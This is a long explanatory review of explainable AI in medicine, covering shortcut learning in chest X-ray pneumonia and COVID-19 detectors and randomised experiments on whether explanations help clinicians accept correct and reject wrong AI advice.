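In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They then tested the networks on new X-rays from the same hospitals and on X-rays from Indiana.

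A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Surprisingly, its AUC was also lower on each hospital's images alone, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. In nearly three-quarters of the pairs used to compute the combined AUC, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without it came from NIH. A model can rank all of these pairs correctly by giving every Mount Sinai patient a higher risk than every NIH patient. Zech and colleagues tested this rule, which ignores the lungs, and its AUC was 0.861.

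For the network to use the same trick, it had to be able to recognise the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to do only that, and it correctly identified more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. They then varied the pneumonia rate at each hospital while keeping the overall rate at 5%:

| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
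|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on images from those hospitals. This is strong evidence that they used the hospital as a shortcut. The Indiana results are less certain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

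Heat maps played a small part in the discovery. They highlighted the corners of the images and the metal tokens that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side. But these maps explained the network that identified hospitals, so they show features a pneumonia detector could have used, without showing that it did. Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

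Another network could perfectly separate portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department. The researchers did not understand why until they looked through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed.

Zech and colleagues concluded that their networks did not rely *exclusively* on signs of disease, and the network trained with equal pneumonia rates still performed well above chance in Indiana. Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that Zech and colleagues "proved" that a model relied on hospital artifacts rather than disease. Zech and colleagues recommended testing such models at a variety of hospitals before using them on patients.

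### COVID-19 detectors and the letters on the film

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) pointed out that many of these teams had taken their positive and negative images from different collections, so any consistent difference between the collections, such as the style of the lettering, would predict the diagnosis. The article appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

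A similar dataset combined 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative images from NIH. Networks trained on it had an AUC of about 0.99 on new images from the same collections. On images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, the AUC fell to 0.76, about half as far above the 0.5 expected from chance. Networks trained on the Spanish images had an AUC of 0.70 on the first dataset.

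These tests revealed a problem but not its cause, so the researchers made saliency maps using expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters marking left and right, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the image.

The team also trained networks to redraw negative X-rays to look positive, and vice versa. Making an X-ray look positive clouded the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but the networks often changed the lettering and borders too. This method shows how the two groups of images differ, but not whether the detectors use those differences. DeGrave and colleagues therefore ran the redrawn images through the detectors, which reliably gave the opposite diagnosis.

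*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes a test of whether side markers on X-rays influenced a model's COVID-19 predictions. Researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to nearly 50%. The positive image's probability fell only slightly, staying near 99%, although its log-odds fell by more than half. Both changes in log-odds were larger than those from almost all of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers had similar effects in a random sample of the images.

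The team cropped the images to remove most of the text and retrained the networks, but this did not improve their performance at the other hospitals. DeGrave suggests that the networks switched to other shortcuts, such as the size of the lungs in the picture. Training new networks on positive and negative images from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period helped more. Although these networks had about a twentieth as many training images, the AUC on the first dataset rose from 0.70 to 0.80. The saliency maps still highlighted some possible shortcuts.

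In this case, testing on other hospitals' images showed that the networks were unreliable, while the explanations suggested causes that the researchers could confirm by editing images. Explanations can also reveal a shortcut that works equally well at every hospital tested, which external testing would miss. But the maps didn't clearly reveal one likely shortcut, the patient's sex, because sex affects many parts of an X-ray. More men than women had COVID-19 in both datasets, so sex could help a network predict the disease. The researchers had to train the same kind of network to recognise sex from X-rays. Its success showed that a COVID-19 detector could use this shortcut, but didn't show that any detector had used it.

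### Faults that explanations missed

Some of the original COVID-19 teams had also published saliency maps, for one to three X-rays each, and reported no shortcuts. COVID-Net's developers, for example, showed three. DeGrave and colleagues trained a network of the same design on similar data and found the same large drop in accuracy at other hospitals. They suspect that COVID-Net had also learned shortcuts, but they could not confirm this. If it had, its developers looked at explanations of a faulty model without noticing the fault, perhaps because they examined too few images or because their method did not highlight the shortcuts.

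Developers can overlook faults even in a readable model. The pneumonia team of the 1990s found the asthma rule but, according to Caruana and colleagues, did not recognise the similar problems with chronic lung disease and chest pain. Readers are more likely to notice a pattern that contradicts what they know. Everyone on the project could see the asthma rule was odd, but readers might never question a misleading pattern that fits medical expectations, such as a high diuretic dose that raises the predicted risk. An explanation of the inputs can also fail to reveal a badly chosen outcome, as in a care programme that predicts patients' costs instead of their illness.

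Researchers have found other faults without using explanations. DeGrave describes a skin-cancer detector, approved for sale in Europe, that relied partly on the purple ink surgeons use to mark skin. Researchers discovered this by comparing its outputs before and after they marked patients' skin. Other researchers compared subgroups of patients and found that detectors of collapsed lungs relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after diagnosis.

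*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) looks for shortcuts in the data itself, using networks that can each detect only one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate patients with COVID-19 from those without, the property is a possible shortcut. Both shortcuts appeared in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither appeared in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) offers free software for checking X-ray collections before anyone trains a model on them.

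### What a fair detection rate would require

The published cases show that explanations can help developers find serious faults, but not how often they do, because researchers are unlikely to write a paper about saliency maps that revealed nothing unusual. The people reading the explanations also had time and expertise. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that DeGrave's team audited hundreds of models and classified thousands of X-rays, and the team describes thorough audits with saliency maps as highly labour-intensive.

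A fair estimate would need many models with known faults, mixed with models that have passed extensive checks. Researchers could plant the faults, as with the admission form in the discharge model. Some faults should look medically sensible and others absurd, and readers should not know which models are faulty or how many.

A test of explanations should include sound models as well as faulty ones, because readers can flag a sound model by mistake. Suppose 20 of 100 models are faulty, and readers flag 14 of those and 24 of the 80 sound ones. They find 70% of the faulty models, but only 14 of their 38 warnings are correct. If researchers published only the 14 successes, the method would look far more reliable than it is. To measure a detection rate of about 70% to within 10 percentage points, they would need roughly 80 faulty models, even if every reader were equally skilled.

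The study would also need a comparison group that spent the same time on the same models without explanations, testing them at other hospitals and examining the data. Zech and colleagues found most of their evidence this way, so some of the faults credited to explanations might have been found without them. A third group could use both approaches.

Until someone runs such a study, developers have good reason to use explanations to look for faults, provided they confirm each suspicion by changing the input or the data. DeGrave and colleagues call explainable AI a prerequisite for using a model on patients. That may be a sensible precaution, but a hospital should not treat a normal-looking explanation as evidence that the model is safe. Developers may also detect faults at a much higher rate than clinicians, who have far less time.

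## Randomised experiments with clinicians

Lawmakers and regulators hope that explanations will help doctors notice when a model is wrong. A developer can spend weeks investigating one odd heat map, but a doctor reads the explanation for her patient in a minute or two, without being told whether the model is wrong in that case. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving clinicians a model's advice with and without them and counting how many decisions the clinicians get right.

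Most of these experiments are vignette studies, in which clinicians judge cases presented as text or images instead of patients in their care. The researchers know the right answer to each case, so they can give clinicians wrong advice on purpose without harming anyone.

### Separating the explanation from the advice

To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same model advice without it. Suppose radiologists diagnose 70% of cases correctly alone, 78% with a model's answer, and 79% with the answer and a heat map. A study that compared only the first and last figures would report a 9-point gain from explainable AI, although the heat map added 1 point.

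They also need to vary whether the advice is right. Over-reliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. An explanation can reduce one and increase the other, so its overall effect on accuracy depends on how often the model is right:

$$\Delta=p\,\Delta_{\text{right}}+(1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of cases with correct advice, and the two terms on the right-hand side are the changes in accuracy that the explanation causes when the advice is correct and when it is wrong. Suppose an explanation makes doctors more likely to follow any advice but no better at spotting mistakes. It raises their accuracy by 5 points when the advice is correct and lowers it by 15 points when the advice is wrong. Overall accuracy then rises by 3 points if the model is correct in 90% of cases, but falls by 1 point if it is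 correct in 70%.

### A biased model and 457 clinicians

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *JAMA*, varied both the explanation and the quality of the advice. Their participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each case described a patient with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop supplying enough oxygen or clearing enough carbon dioxide. The clinicians saw the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each to be a cause.

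In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see a model's predictions alone and 226 to see them with image-based explanations. The clinicians first assessed two cases without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six cases with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one.

| Change from the 73.0% baseline | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
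|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model improved it, and explanations made little difference to either effect. Among clinicians shown the biased model, those who also saw explanations were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

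The explanations may still have been useful, because the interval includes a worthwhile benefit as well as a small harm. But even a benefit of 7.2 points would have recovered less than two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased predictions, so a hospital could not have relied on these explanations to make the biased model safe.

On the central estimates, predictions shown without explanations would do more harm than good once the model was biased for about a fifth of patients. With explanations, that threshold rises to about a third. The difference could be due to chance, but both thresholds are low enough to be a concern for a hospital that hasn't tested its model on its own patients.

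### Radiologists and a language model's reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reported a much more encouraging result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, for 2,020 assessments. The cases came from a quiz series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each had a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans. The radiologists typed their own diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

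The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group had no help, and the other three each saw GPT-4's output from a different prompt. OpenAI has since superseded this language model. The first prompt asked for a diagnosis, the second for five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, and the third for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left in all the model's mistakes.

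In one case, a 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, and scans showed a mass behind it and many more in her liver. The simple prompt produced three short paragraphs suggesting a cancer that had spread, probably from the eye. The step-by-step prompt produced a list of findings under headings, with a sentence explaining why each finding pointed to melanoma of the eye.

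Radiologists who saw chain-of-thought explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the simple answer (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw five diagnoses (3.2 to 16.3). Those who saw the simple answer were 5.0 points more accurate than those without help, but this difference was not statistically significant.

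The 7.2-point difference comes closest to measuring the effect of the explanation, but changing the prompt also changed how often the advice was right. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step and 15 when asked for a simple answer. One more right answer in 20 could raise a group's accuracy by up to 5 points even if nobody read the reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the chain-of-thought group still did better. Second, they kept only the cases in which the model's output was equally correct or incorrect in every format. Accuracy was then 94.0% with chain of thought and 89.6% with the simple answer, and the difference was no longer significant. The second check is easier to interpret, but it could have missed a real effect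 because it used fewer cases and left out those in which the advice made the most difference. The advantage over the simple answer was also not significant in a further analysis that adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

The paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors to identify and correct the model's errors. How often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model supports a different explanation:

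| Model's output | Simple answer | Chain of thought | Five diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | No such cases | 63.3% |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 30.4% | 80.0% |

For the list of five, the table counts agreement with the first diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong advice much less often with chain of thought than with the list, but about as often as with the simple answer, so the reasoning didn't help them catch more errors than the answer alone. The largest difference between chain of thought and the simple answer appeared when the model gave a bad reason for a correct diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the full reasoning then agreed with the model 94% of the time, which improved their scores but doesn't suggest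 that they were checking the argument.

The list may have done badly because it looked complete. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors who see five named diagnoses are less likely to think of a sixth. If so, the FDA's preference for a list of options over a single output could worsen over-reliance.

The groups were also small, with 23 to 30 radiologists in each, and 42 of the 156 people who agreed to take part didn't finish. The simple answers sometimes included a brief reason, and averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for chain of thought. The experiment is good evidence that the form of a language model's output affects doctors, but weak evidence that the model's reasoning helps them detect mistakes, especially as the stated reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

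### Boxes on a chest X-ray

Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues compared two kinds of visual explanation. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), 220 doctors each assessed eight chest X-rays with suggestions from a simulated AI assistant. Of these doctors, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Local explanations drew a box around the suspicious area, while what the study called global explanations showed similar images from earlier cases.

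When the advice was right, doctors were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with similar images, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three-quarters of the advice was right, so the formula above gives boxes an overall advantage of about 5 points, all of it from cases in which the advice was right.

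The boxes also made doctors quicker to accept or reject the advice, even when it was wrong. The researchers call this speed "simple trust", meaning roughly reliance without verification. A box helps a busy doctor work efficiently because it shows her where to look, but it may also lead her to stop looking elsewhere.

Every suggestion came with one of the two types of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either type is better than advice without an explanation. Accuracy was low when the advice was wrong, but some of those X-rays may have been difficult to read even without the advice, so the experiment also can't show how much of the low accuracy the assistant caused.

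Two other chest X-ray experiments did compare advice with and without explanations. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) found that annotations on the image helped doctors who were not radiologists. All the advice in the study was correct, so an annotation that made doctors trust it more could only have helped them.

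In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, which gives diseased and healthy X-rays equal weight, was 79.1% with unexplained AI and 83.8% with explained AI. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the whole gain must have come from a drop in false alarms, from about 32% of healthy X-rays to about 23%. This is useful because a false alarm can lead to another scan or a biopsy, but the explanations did not help radiologists find more lesions. In a parallel experiment on manufacturing inspection, the detection rate did differ between the groups, so results from other kinds of worker may not carry over to doctors.

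### Mammograms: heat maps that halved over-reliance

The clearest evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance comes from a small study of breast radiologists by Pesapane and colleagues, published in *European Radiology*. *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026), an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope, reports that six radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked first alone, then with AI recommendations, and finally with both the recommendations and Grad-CAM heat maps.

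The AI rated each mammogram on a standard scale of suspicion. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of the ratings by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible. The radiologists saw the AI's rating before forming their own opinion in half of those cases and afterwards in the other half.

When the AI's wrong rating came first, radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without heat maps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. When it came second, they changed a correct first impression to match it in 33.9% of readings without heat maps and 17.2% with them. The least experienced radiologists gained the most. Their error rate in the AI-first cases fell from 41.7% without heat maps to 20.0% with them.

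These large effects contradict the results of Jabbour and colleagues. But the heat maps always came in the third round, when the radiologists had already seen every mammogram twice. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, or from a growing suspicion that the AI was unreliable. A month's break makes it harder to remember individual images but doesn't remove what a radiologist has learned about the tool. The researchers could have separated the effect of the heat maps from the effect of experience by giving half the radiologists the heat maps in the second round.

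The way the researchers created the errors may also have helped radiologists spot them. If the researchers changed the rating but kept the original heat map, the map still reflected the model's real output. A radiologist might then have seen a bright patch over a suspicious lump next to a rating that was too low, and rejected the rating. When a model makes its own mistake, the same faulty calculation produces both the rating and the map, so they are less likely to conflict.

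The size of the effect is also uncertain. After adjustment, heat maps multiplied the odds of following a wrong first rating by 0.56, but the raw counts give about 0.38. Either figure would be a worthwhile reduction. However, the study had only six readers from one hospital, so it justifies repeating the experiment with the rounds in random order but not yet relying on heat maps in screening.

### Rejecting good advice

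Regulators have focused mostly on over-reliance, but doctors also lose accuracy when they ignore a correct model. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 125 participants from 10 countries. Each participant checked 50 head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull, once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with both a prediction and annotations on the scan. Unlike the mammogram study, this one randomised the order.

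*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes the version that *The Lancet Digital Health* later published. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers, and the AI's advice was right for 80% of the scans. Compared with no AI, correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.84. With that increase, a reader who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right 88% of the time.

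This figure includes the benefit of receiving a correct answer, so it doesn't measure the effect of the annotations alone. Gaube and colleagues do report in their preprint that annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding, but they call for countermeasures that go beyond current explanation methods. Participants read a scan 1.8 seconds faster with correct annotated advice than without AI, but the difference was not significant.

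The finding that under-reliance did more harm depends partly on how often the AI was right. With 40 right predictions and 10 wrong ones, a reader who rejects 15% of the right advice makes 6 mistakes, while a reader who follows half of the wrong advice makes 5. As models improve, readers will have more chances to reject right advice and fewer to follow wrong advice.

*Calibrating Reliance* reports similar results from simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI, heart tracings and endoscopy. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The advice raised their average accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Ignoring good advice was more common and more harmful than following bad advice.

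If under-reliance is the bigger problem, a hospital might reasonably want explanations that make doctors more willing to accept the model's advice. But the rules give explanations a different purpose. Using them to increase acceptance also makes the hospital more dependent on the model being right, because they may also accompany its mistakes.

### Unsafe doses and the order of events

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues studied 19 intensive-care doctors in a hospital's simulation suite. The doctors made a prescribing decision, saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation with explanations, and decided again. The researchers tracked where the doctors looked.

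The doctors responded differently to safe and unsafe recommendations. But in *Clinical Evaluation Framework Using Behavioural & Visual Attention Read-Outs for Explainable AI*, the same team concludes that the explanations did not protect doctors from poor advice, and questions their use as a safeguard. A doctor may reject a dose because she knows from her training that it is too high, in which case an explanation would add no protection. In an earlier prescribing experiment, the team had also found that doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness poorly predicted their behaviour.

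The eye-tracking study had 19 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit. A larger study in *Nature Medicine* reached a similar result with images. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians resisted incorrect advice best when they saw only the model's prediction. DHInsights, describing what appears to be the same study, says that explanations written by a language model did not make doctors significantly more accurate than the prediction alone, but did bring their confidence closer to their actual accuracy. That could help patients, since a doctor who knows she is unsure can order another test or ask a colleague.

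According to HospiMedica, clinicians also relied more on the AI when they saw an explanation before making their own assessment. The study therefore suggests that software should make doctors commit to a first opinion before it shows them anything. This is sensible but may not help much. In the mammogram study, wrong ratings misled radiologists almost as often when shown second (33.9%) as when shown first (36.1%). Doctors in the chest X-ray experiment looked at each image before seeing the advice, and still got only about a quarter of the cases right when the advice was wrong. Asking for a first opinion might also make doctors more attached to it, which would worsen under-reliance.

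### The results side by side

The experiments differ in their tasks, models and measures, so their results can't be averaged. Where possible, the table gives the difference in results between explained and unexplained advice.

| Study | Task | Explanation | When advice was right | When advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Causes of respiratory failure | Image-based | 1.5 points more accurate (standard model) | 2.3 points more accurate, not significant (biased model) |
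| Spitzer and colleagues | Diagnosis from CT and MRI | Chain of thought | Followed 91–94% of the time, against 81–90% | Followed 30% of the time, against 25–31% |
| Prinster and colleagues, reported by RSNA | Chest X-rays | Boxes, compared with similar images | 92.8% accurate, against 85.3% | 23.6% accurate, against 26.1%, not significant |
| Gaube and colleagues | Chest X-rays | Annotations | Helped non-radiologists | Not tested |
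| *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* | Lung lesions on chest X-rays | Explained predictions | 4.7 points more accurate over all cases | Not separated |
| Pesapane and colleagues, reported by AuntMinnieEurope | Mammograms | Heat maps | Not separated from the effect of the advice | Followed 18% of the time, against 36% |
| Gaube and colleagues | Bleeding on head CT | Annotations | Less under-reliance | No reduction reported |
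| Nagendran and colleagues | Intensive-care prescribing | Shown with the recommendation | Not separated | No rescue from unsafe advice |
| *Nature Medicine* study, reported by HospiMedica | Diagnosis from images | Several forms of output | No significant gain overall | Resisted best without an explanation |

In most of these experiments, explanations helped doctors accept good advice more than they helped them reject bad advice. One reason is that the explanation for a wrong answer can look as neat as the explanation for a right one. A box around a patch of lung looks the same whether the patch is pneumonia or a harmless shadow. An explanation can help a doctor reject bad advice only if it looks different when the model is wrong and she can see the difference.

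A radiologist is least able to spot a model's mistake when she most needs its advice. If she knows that a shadow is harmless, she will ignore a box the model draws around it, and would have ignored the diagnosis without the box too. If she isn't sure, she may take the box as a second piece of evidence, although it comes from the same model and adds no independent support. An explanation can expose a mistake only if it gives her something she can check but wouldn't otherwise have checked.

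This could explain why heat maps worked for the mammograms, if the maps gave the radiologists a reason to look again at a particular patch of tissue. It may also explain why the effects vary between people. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) studied clinicians who estimated the age of a pregnancy from images, using a model that explained its estimates by comparing the images with examples. The explanations brought no significant gain on average and made some clinicians less accurate, so an average near zero can combine gains for some clinicians with losses for others.

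### Showing the model's record instead

A hospital could also give a doctor evidence of how reliable the model is for patients like hers, without explaining how it produced the score. The discharge program might show that, for the 200 past patients most similar to the woman with heart failure, the model predicted a 32% chance of return but only 21% came back. The doctor would learn that the score tends to be too high for such patients, and would not have to judge whether "plus 3 points for poor kidney function" is reasonable.

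The similar images in the chest X-ray experiment showed doctors what earlier cases looked like, but not how often the assistant had been right about them. A record of the assistant's past accuracy provides that information. It is also easier to verify than an explanation, because the hospital can compare past predictions with what happened.

But someone has to decide which patients count as similar, and a narrow definition leaves few of them. If a model was right in 16 of 20 similar cases, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The record also describes a group, so clinicians couldn't tell from it that the laboratory had mixed up this woman's blood sample. Researchers would have to test the record as they would any explanation, by comparing it with the model's advice alone, both in cases where the model is right and in cases where it is wrong.

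### What vignettes leave out

Researchers include many AI errors in these experiments so that they have enough to study. Half of the AI predictions that Jabbour and colleagues showed came from the biased model, and the advice was wrong in 30% of the mammograms, 25% of the chest X-rays and 20% of the head scans. A model in daily use should be wrong much less often. Doctors who have seen hundreds of correct predictions may stop reading the explanations, and an hour-long experiment can't reproduce that.

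Conversely, a doctor who uses the same tool for a year may learn where it fails, which a participant who sees eight X-rays has no chance to do. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that they measured performance at one point in time and did not assess harm to patients.

In a vignette, the doctor can't examine the patient, telephone the laboratory or wait an hour and look again. An explanation would be most likely to expose an error in the data by prompting one of these steps. If the explanation for the heart-failure patient's score pointed to her kidney result, for example, a doctor treating her could repeat the blood test. Vignettes may therefore underestimate the benefit of explanations that prompt such checks. They may also overestimate how carefully doctors read in practice, since participants usually have no other patients waiting.

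Some experiments, including the one by Prinster and colleagues, use a simulated model to control its mistakes. The explanations are simulated too, so there is no real calculation for them to represent faithfully or unfaithfully. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, excluded such studies from their review of 82 experiments and user tests because real models and explanation methods have limitations that a simulation can leave out. Simulated boxes on images can show how doctors react to boxes in general, but a hospital still has to check whether its own software draws them in the right places.

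A trial with real patients would answer more of these questions, but it would have to be large. Suppose a model is wrong for 5% of patients, and explanations halve the share of wrong advice that doctors follow, from 36% to 18%, as in the mammogram study. Out of 1,000 patients, doctors would follow wrong advice for 9 instead of 18. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 2,600 patients in each group, and more if each doctor treated many of them. Showing an effect on deaths or complications would take even more patients, because many wrong decisions do no lasting harm.

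Participants in an experiment also have to look at the AI's advice, whereas doctors on a ward can ignore it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes an emergency department trial in which the AI was accurate but tired doctors stopped clicking on it as their shifts went on.

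## Interviews and observed use: what clinicians and officials do with explanations

Researchers interview clinicians, or ask them to think aloud while working through cases, to learn what they need from a tool, whether it fits their work and why they ignore its advice. Usage data can show that tired emergency doctors stopped clicking on an AI's advice, but not why. Interviews and think-aloud sessions can't show that explanations improve decisions, because what people say about an explanation may not match how they use it, and many of the cases have no agreed right answer.

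### Twenty-four clinicians and a sepsis model

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, watched 24 intensive-care clinicians from an American hospital system choose treatments for sepsis. The clinicians worked over Zoom on real past cases, so their choices could not affect the patients.

The researchers rebuilt a well-known model called the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that tighten blood vessels to raise blood pressure. The model sorts patients into 750 groups by their vital signs and test results. For each group, it uses past records to estimate which of 25 dose combinations would lead to the fewest deaths. Confounding can distort such estimates, and nobody had yet tested the model's advice on new patients. The researchers deliberately picked four cases in which the model disagreed with what most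 doctors had done.

Each clinician treated the first patient without AI and the second with a written recommendation. For the third, the researchers added a SHAP chart. For the fourth, they replaced the SHAP chart with one that ranked five treatments and showed how often past clinicians had chosen each.

On seven-point scales, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with the text alone, and they rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time in every format, compared with 33% when they couldn't see the recommendation. Clinicians always saw the formats in the same order, so familiarity may explain some of the increase in ratings. With only 24 decisions per format, the study may also have been too small to detect a modest change in how often clinicians followed the recommendation.

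The recordings revealed four ways of using the advice:

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Never let the advice change a decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | Sometimes took part of the advice, such as the fluids but not the vasopressor, or delayed part of it |
| Consider | 3 | Followed the advice completely or not at all, depending on how sure they were |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

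Half of the clinicians negotiated with the AI's advice, a response that an experiment recording only "followed" or "rejected" would miss. One accepted the recommended vasopressor, noticed that the patient had received no fluids, and decided to give some as well. Clinicians who saw the AI's advice agreed with the choice most senior doctors had made without AI in 50% of decisions, compared with 63% without the advice, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Of the 36 decisions that departed from the senior doctors' choice, only six fully matched the AI's. The advice may have moved some clinicians away from usual practice without leading them to adopt the model's full plan. Nobody knows which plan would have been best for these patients.

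Another problem was that the SHAP chart showed why the model had put a patient in a particular group, but not why it recommended fluids for that group, which was what clinicians wanted to know. One clinician couldn't see why a low blood urea nitrogen, a test related to kidney function, would be a reason to start fluids instead of vasopressors, and went against the advice. The chart didn't explain this because the recommendation came from how earlier patients in the group had fared after different treatments.

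Sivaraman and colleagues made the chart by training separate models to predict which patients belonged to each group and computing SHAP values for those models. They note that this combination gave more "clinically sensible" explanations than the alternatives they tried. "Clinically sensible" is a judgement of plausibility, so the clinicians' approval of the chart is not evidence that it was faithful.

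Clinicians also rejected the advice for reasons that no explanation could have removed. Eleven wanted to examine the patient, for instance by raising her legs to see whether more blood returning to the heart would help. Eight expected the AI to follow the sepsis guidelines, which call for fluids before vasopressors. The model's dose levels were also strange, and one clinician compared 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". The developers had divided past doses into equal-sized groups, and most four-hour periods in the records probably involved little fluid, which would explain the small doses. The developers can fix the dose levels, but they might never have discovered the problem by counting how often clinicians agreed with the model.

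### When two explanations disagree

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, 2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care what they would do when two attribution methods disagreed about the same patient. The tool in their study predicts whether a patient will set off the hospital's early warning alarm, up to eight hours ahead.

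For each of two patients, the participants saw two lists, one from each method, of the three factors that had contributed most to the alert. For the first patient, the vital sign that triggered the alarm was at the top of one list and missing from the other. For the second, both lists included the sign but ranked it differently.

Most participants weren't troubled by the disagreement as long as the alert was right. They would check the patient either way, and several said that different evidence often leads to the same decision. This makes sense for an alert that staff use only to decide whom to see first, but a wrong explanation could do more harm if it influenced the choice of drug. One senior doctor said they would trust such a tool to list urgent patients but not to choose drugs or doses.

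Every alert in the study was correct, so the interviews can't show whether conflicting explanations would help clinicians spot a false alert. The comparison with the alarm also doesn't measure faithfulness. If the model predicted a fall in blood pressure from a rising heart rate, a faithful explanation would name the heart rate and seem to miss the cause of the alarm. One doctor preferred the second method because it fitted their own view of the case, and 12 of the 14 participants said that such a fit increased their trust. Clinicians who choose between explanations this way will tend to pick the one that confirms what they already think.

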